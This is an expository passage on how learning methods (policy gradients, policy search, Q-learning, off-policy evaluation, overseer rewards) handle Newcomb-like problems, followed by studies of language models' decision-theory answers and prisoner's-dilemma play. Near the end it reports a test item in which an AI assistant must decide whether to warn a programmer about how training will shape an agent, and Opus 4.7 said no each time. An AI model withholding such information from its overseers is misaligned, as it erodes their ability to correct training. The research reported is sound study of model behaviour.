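| Tails, agent pays | −100 | p | 0.5 | −50 | 0 |
| Tails, agent refuses | 0 | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | −50 | 5,000 |

The true slope is 4,950, but the learner follows a slope of −50 and pays less and less often. When it lowers p from 0.5 to 0.4, it saves $5 a game in payments and loses $500 a game in prizes. The lost prize money does lower its rewards, but only in games where it took no action, so the method has nothing to adjust in response. Subtracting the average reward from each game's reward, a common way to reduce noise, doesn't change the expected slope.

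The method works if the training code can record Omega's simulated choice as an action of the same policy. The heads history with a predicted payment then has α equal to p, its payoff of 5,000 moves into the first sum, and the learner finds the right slope. Algorithms for forgetful players also treat a simulation as one more decision in the same information set. The training code can't do this when Omega instead predicts by reading source code or by forming a general impression of the agent.

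An agent can also learn to pay through repetition, for a different reason. Suppose Omega assumes that the agent will do whatever it did the last time the coin landed tails. Paying now costs $100 and secures $10,000 in every heads game until the next tails. A learner that treats the series as one task, and gives the next game even 2% of the weight of the present one, will learn to pay. But it pays because it will collect prizes in later games, so it has no such reason to pay in a game it knows is the last.

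In counterfactual blackmail, the omitted term makes a program learn to give in. Let x be the probability that it pays once it sees the virus, and suppose the researcher attacks if a single simulated choice is to pay. With losses in millions of dollars, the ex ante score is

−x · [100x + 150(1 − x)] = −150x + 50x²

A program with x at 0.1 scores −14.5, and the slope there is −140, so it should pay less often. The policy gradient treats the frequency of attacks as fixed. It includes only the 50 saved by paying in the tenth of cases where an attack comes, so its slope is +5. The program gradually learns to pay and ends up losing 100 every time.

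If x is exactly zero, no attack ever comes, so the program's instruction for the virus receives no training signal. In a neural network, training on other tasks may still change that instruction, because the same parameters produce all the network's behaviour. Once the program pays even occasionally, attacks resume and the policy gradient increases x.

### Searching over whole policies

A designer who tests complete policies doesn't have to assign credit to individual actions. The designer fixes a candidate policy, lets Omega respond to it, plays many games that include both coin results, and averages all the rewards. The designer repeats this for each candidate and keeps the one with the highest average. In counterfactual mugging, never paying averages 0, paying half the time averages 2,475, and always paying averages 4,950.

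The policy the search selects depends on how the designer sets up the tests. If every game starts after the coin has landed tails, always paying averages −100, so the search selects refusal. It also selects refusal if Omega keeps using a prediction about an earlier version of the agent, because every candidate then receives the same prizes on heads. The search finds the best ex ante policy only if the tests include the heads branch, which the deployed agent may never reach, and the predictor responds to the policy being tested.

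Testing is also slow, because one lucky coin toss outweighs a hundred payments. To compare a policy that pays 50% of the time with one that pays 60%, the designer needs about 650 games for each before the expected difference of $495 is twice its standard error. If Omega rewards only agents that are certain to pay, small increases in the probability of paying don't help, so the search has to try a policy that always pays.

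Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on learners that assign values directly to policies. Such learners usually converge on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. If the learner chooses its policy before the coin lands, that policy also has the best ex ante score. They also mention a proposal to train a system to predict a policy's expected utility from its description. This could save the designer from testing every candidate, though they consider its practicality an open question.

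### Learning a value for each action

Many reinforcement learners estimate how much future reward to expect from each action in each state, and store these estimates, called Q-values, in a table. They usually take the action with the highest Q-value, occasionally try others, and update the Q-values as rewards come in. In counterfactual mugging, the Q-value after tails settles at −100 for paying and 0 for refusing, so the learner refuses.

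Bell and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a learner's policy can converge only to one that is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. A policy is ratifiable in a state if every action it ever takes there has the highest expected reward available, given that the environment is responding to that same policy. The conditions are that the learner's Q-values become accurate if its policy converges, and that it eventually almost always takes an action with the highest Q-value.

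In their version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing earns a reward 5 higher than one-boxing under any given policy, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that keeps exploring can't converge to any other policy, even though always one-boxing would earn it twice as much. Cooper and colleagues' causal agent could ratify one-boxing because it thought it might be the predictor's simulation. A Q-value can't account for this possibility because it averages only the rewards that followed the learner's real actions.

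Bell and colleagues assume that the predictor foresees the learner's policy but not the action the learner draws from it. If the predictor instead foresees each individual action with 99% accuracy, one-boxing is followed by an average of $990,000 in the standard version of the problem and two-boxing by $11,000, so an ordinary learner learns that one-boxing pays better. Foreseeing individual actions doesn't help the learner in counterfactual mugging, because the learner takes no action on the heads branch that the prize could follow.

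A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions change smoothly enough with the policy, but a learner may never settle on one. In Death in Damascus, a man tries to avoid the city Death has picked, which is either Damascus or Aleppo. Suppose that Death picks each city with the probability the man's policy gives it, and that surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which is worth 5 on average, and it is also the only ratifiable policy. Many learners choose the action with the highest current estimate in all but a small share of cases, so they never choose between the cities with equal probability. Such a learner stays in Damascus until its estimate for Aleppo is higher, then stays in Aleppo until its estimate for Damascus is higher, and can't converge.

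Learners that give similar probabilities to actions with similar values can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5. It reliably learned the best policy, going to Aleppo two thirds of the time, as long as it reduced its randomness slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions in which even this kind of learner almost surely never converges. The only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often, but whenever the learner gets close to it, the rewards move it away again.

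Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Suppose a learner plays a game against an opponent who draws from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because an agent that switches to a while its opponent still chooses b gets nothing. A learner can therefore converge to always choosing b, which earns half the best reward.

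Exploration also matters, because a learner that stops trying an action may never find out that the action would have brought a higher reward. Without the requirement of endless exploration, the theorem implies only that all the actions the learner keeps taking must be equally good, which is true of any deterministic policy. A learner that happened to one-box from the start and stopped exploring could therefore keep one-boxing and get a good result, but only because it never learned what two-boxing would bring.

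Bell and colleagues still see value-based methods as a realistic starting point, because most real problems are only partly policy-dependent. They hope these methods can be extended to detect and correct the failures.

### Scoring a policy with another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation uses records of an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, without running the new one. The standard method, importance sampling, weights each recorded episode by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the old policy took an action 10% of the time and the new one always takes it, episodes with that action get a weight of ten and the others get zero.

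The estimate becomes unreliable when the two policies are very different. If the new policy takes an action five times in a row that the old policy took 10% of the time, only one recorded episode in 100,000 is relevant, and it has a weight of 100,000. If the old policy never took the action, the records contain nothing to reweight. Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) point out in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that no amount of further data from the old policy helps in that case.

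The method fails on counterfactual mugging even when the records include both paying and refusing. Suppose the old policy paid 10% of the time. The agent takes no action on heads, so those episodes keep a weight of 1 and contribute 0.5 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 500 to the estimate for any new policy. On tails, reweighting gives the correct contribution of −50 for a policy of always paying. The method therefore estimates 450 for always paying and 500 for never paying, but the true scores are 4,950 and 0. Omega's recorded payouts on heads were responses to the old policy, and weights based on the agent's actions can't adjust them for a new one.

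If the records can't supply a branch, a model has to. The simplest approach is to run the new policy in a simulated environment, but any errors in the simulation then carry over into the score. Buesing and colleagues propose a method that relies less on invented situations, called counterfactually-guided policy search. Their model has two parts. "Scenarios" are random quantities that the agent can't influence, such as what a company is really like to work for. Fixed rules then determine what happens, given the scenario and the agent's actions. For each recorded episode, the method does the following:

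1. It infers which scenarios could have produced what the old policy observed.
2. It replaces the old policy with the new one and leaves the scenario as it was.
3. It uses the rules to work out what would have happened.

In their example, Alice joined one of two companies and regrets it. From her experience and a friend's report, she can infer what she would have found at the other company. She doesn't need an accurate picture of companies in general to do this.

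Buesing and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the model matches the real environment. With an imperfect model, they expect the method to beat pure simulation when the model's rules are accurate but the mix of scenarios is hard to describe. They report that the method improved both policy evaluation and the policies themselves on a version of Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) where the agent sees only part of the grid.

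The method's answer to counterfactual mugging depends on where the modeller puts Omega's prediction. If the prediction is part of the scenario, step 2 leaves it unchanged, and paying scores an average of $50 less than refusing. If the model instead has a rule that derives the prediction from the policy, replacing the policy changes the prediction too. Always paying then earns $10,000 in each recorded heads episode and loses $100 in each tails episode, for an average of $4,950. The average has to include both kinds of episode, because replaying only the tails episodes gives the ex post score of −$100.

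Errors in that rule go straight into the score. Let d be the difference between the rates at which Omega predicts payment for payers and for refusers. Always paying is better than never paying by

5,000d − 50

If the model sets d to 0.03 when it is really zero, paying appears to gain $100 on average but actually loses $50, and training in the model produces an agent that pays and gets nothing in return. If the model sets d to zero when it is really 1, the agent learns to refuse and forgoes $4,950 on average. An agent that only ever meets Omega after tails would see a request for $100 in either case, so it can't correct the mistake from its own experience. It would need evidence about how Omega treats different policies.

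### When an overseer assigns the reward

The reward can come from a person or another program that scores what the agent did, rather than from the outcome itself. Bell and colleagues describe a 2019 paper in which Caspar Oesterheld considers an overseer who assigns rewards according to beliefs about the state of the world. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has beliefs and maximises expected reward, and leaves out the learning process.

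An overseer who scores actions by calculating what they were worth needs a decision theory. An example is Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time and an overseer who sees which boxes the agent took but not what was in them. An overseer who reasons evidentially gives 990,000 points for one-boxing and 11,000 for two-boxing. One who reasons causally always gives 1,000 more points for two-boxing. An agent that wants points, and can't affect the overseer's beliefs in any other way, does what the overseer's theory recommends. If the overseer instead opens the box and awards the actual amount, the agent's choice depends on how the agent itself reasons or learns.

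An overseer can thus supply the term that the policy gradient leaves out. After tails, an overseer who looks only at the consequences gives a reward of −100 for paying and 0 for refusing. One who rewards each answer by the ex ante score of its policy gives 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing. Trained by the same method, only on games where the coin landed tails, the agent learns to refuse in the first case and to pay in the second. The agent never has to reach the heads branch, but the overseer must judge that branch correctly, because any error in the overseer's estimate of d carries over into the agent's behaviour.

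Developers of language models already use judged targets that refer to whole policies. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, post-training was meant to align the model's behaviour with the values in Claude's constitution. That document includes a passage about choosing the best response across everyone who might plausibly send a given message.

Choosing one response for everyone who sends the same message resembles choosing a policy ex ante, except that the other branches actually occur. Suppose a thousand people ask the same question about a chemical. An answer is worth 1 for each of the 990 who have an ordinary reason for asking, and does 200 worth of harm for each of the other 10. Answering everyone scores 990 − 2,000 = −1,010, so the best policy is to refuse. If the harm were 20 for each of the 10, answering would score 790. A model that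 considers only the current conversation would make the same choices, because nothing it has seen rules out the other senders, which leaves a 1% chance that this one is dangerous. If it could verify that a sender was harmless, the best policy and the best action would both be to answer that person.

The two ways of scoring can give different results if people adapt to the policy. If a model answers anybody who claims to be a nurse, more of the dangerous senders will make that claim. A developer relying on records from a model that ignored such claims would therefore overestimate how trustworthy the claims would be once the model acted on them. The developer can still observe this effect after changing the policy, because the people who adapt do go on to send messages.

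### What language models say they would do

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems for testing language models. Some questions test capability by asking what a given decision theory recommends. Others measure attitude by asking what the model itself would do or which arguments it accepts.

More capable models tend to give answers closer to evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) credits Oesterheld and colleagues with first establishing this trend, in 2025, and quotes Anthropic as finding it again in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7. However, favoring evidential theory is different from favoring the ex ante score, because an evidential agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay Omega after tails.

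*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's report about that model, suggests that the trend may be towards functional decision theory, which the test doesn't measure. It notes that Opus 4.7 answers no when asked directly if it endorses evidential decision theory. One commenter replies that evidential and functional decision theory agree on nearly all the questions, so the trend fits either. Another says that only a few cases, including counterfactual mugging and Parfit's hitchhiker, distinguish evidential agents that update from updateless ones.

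Emery Cooper went through the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer:

| What the theories recommend | Questions |
|---|---|
| Evidential (with or without updating) and functional theory all agree | 13 |
| Evidential theory with updating differs from updateless and functional theory | 2 |
| Evidential and functional theory differ because the question names evidential theory | 1 |
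| Unclear | 1 |

Most of the model's departures from the evidential answers are on questions where evidential and functional theory agree. If the model were moving towards functional theory, its departures should be concentrated where the two theories differ. In one of the 13, modelled on the problem of a lesion that makes people smoke, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking. Functional theory recommends smoking there, and so does evidential theory, on the view that a smoker who already feels the urge learns nothing more about the lesion by giving in to it. The answers to the two questions that depend on updating are compatible with an updateless tendency, but two questions are very little evidence.

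Cooper left out another 16 questions that also measure things besides the model's decision theory. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. The test counts this as a causal answer, but a model might give it only because it sees no need for a warning. According to a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the dataset's team tentatively plans to add more questions where updating makes a difference, to measure updatelessness separately.

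### What language models do in games

A model's answer about what it would do may not match what it does when it has to choose. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and collected ten decisions at each level of similarity.

When similarity wasn't mentioned, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it was, six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, often reasoning that it had no control over the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but went back to defecting as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

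Kundu and colleagues explain much of this with a simple model. Suppose that if one player switches from cooperating to defecting, the other follows with probability b. With payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one defects, switching is worth

b · 1 + (1 − b) · 3 = 3 − 2b

This is less than 2 when b is above 1/2, so sufficiently similar players have a selfish reason to cooperate. The models' written reasoning fits this account. The models cited individual gain in every setting but rarely the total for both players, and they mentioned that the two players think alike more often as the stated similarity rose.

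These choices show that some models act on a correlation between their own decision and another player's, but not that they give weight to a branch that an observation has ruled out. An evidential agent that updates on everything it sees would also cooperate with a near-copy of itself, because the other player's choice is still unknown. A test of updatelessness would have to ask the model to pay after it has learned that the profitable branch did not occur.

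The experiments also show that a model can respond to a correlation that doesn't exist. In some versions, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about how the other player decides. Of the five models in this experiment, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B identified such scores as noise, yet they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the random scores much like any others.

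Kundu and colleagues found that cooperation depended on the source of the similarity scores. They calculated real scores from the models' answers to existing tests and let the models play one another. Scores based on moral questions were high, and the players averaged about 1.73 points, close to the 2 for full cooperation. Scores based on a very hard knowledge test were much lower, and the average fell to about 1.02, barely above the payoff for mutual defection. When the models judged similarity themselves from each other's answers and reasoning on the same knowledge test, they gave much higher scores and averaged 1.62 points. The same five models played each time, so the difference came from what they believed about their similarity.
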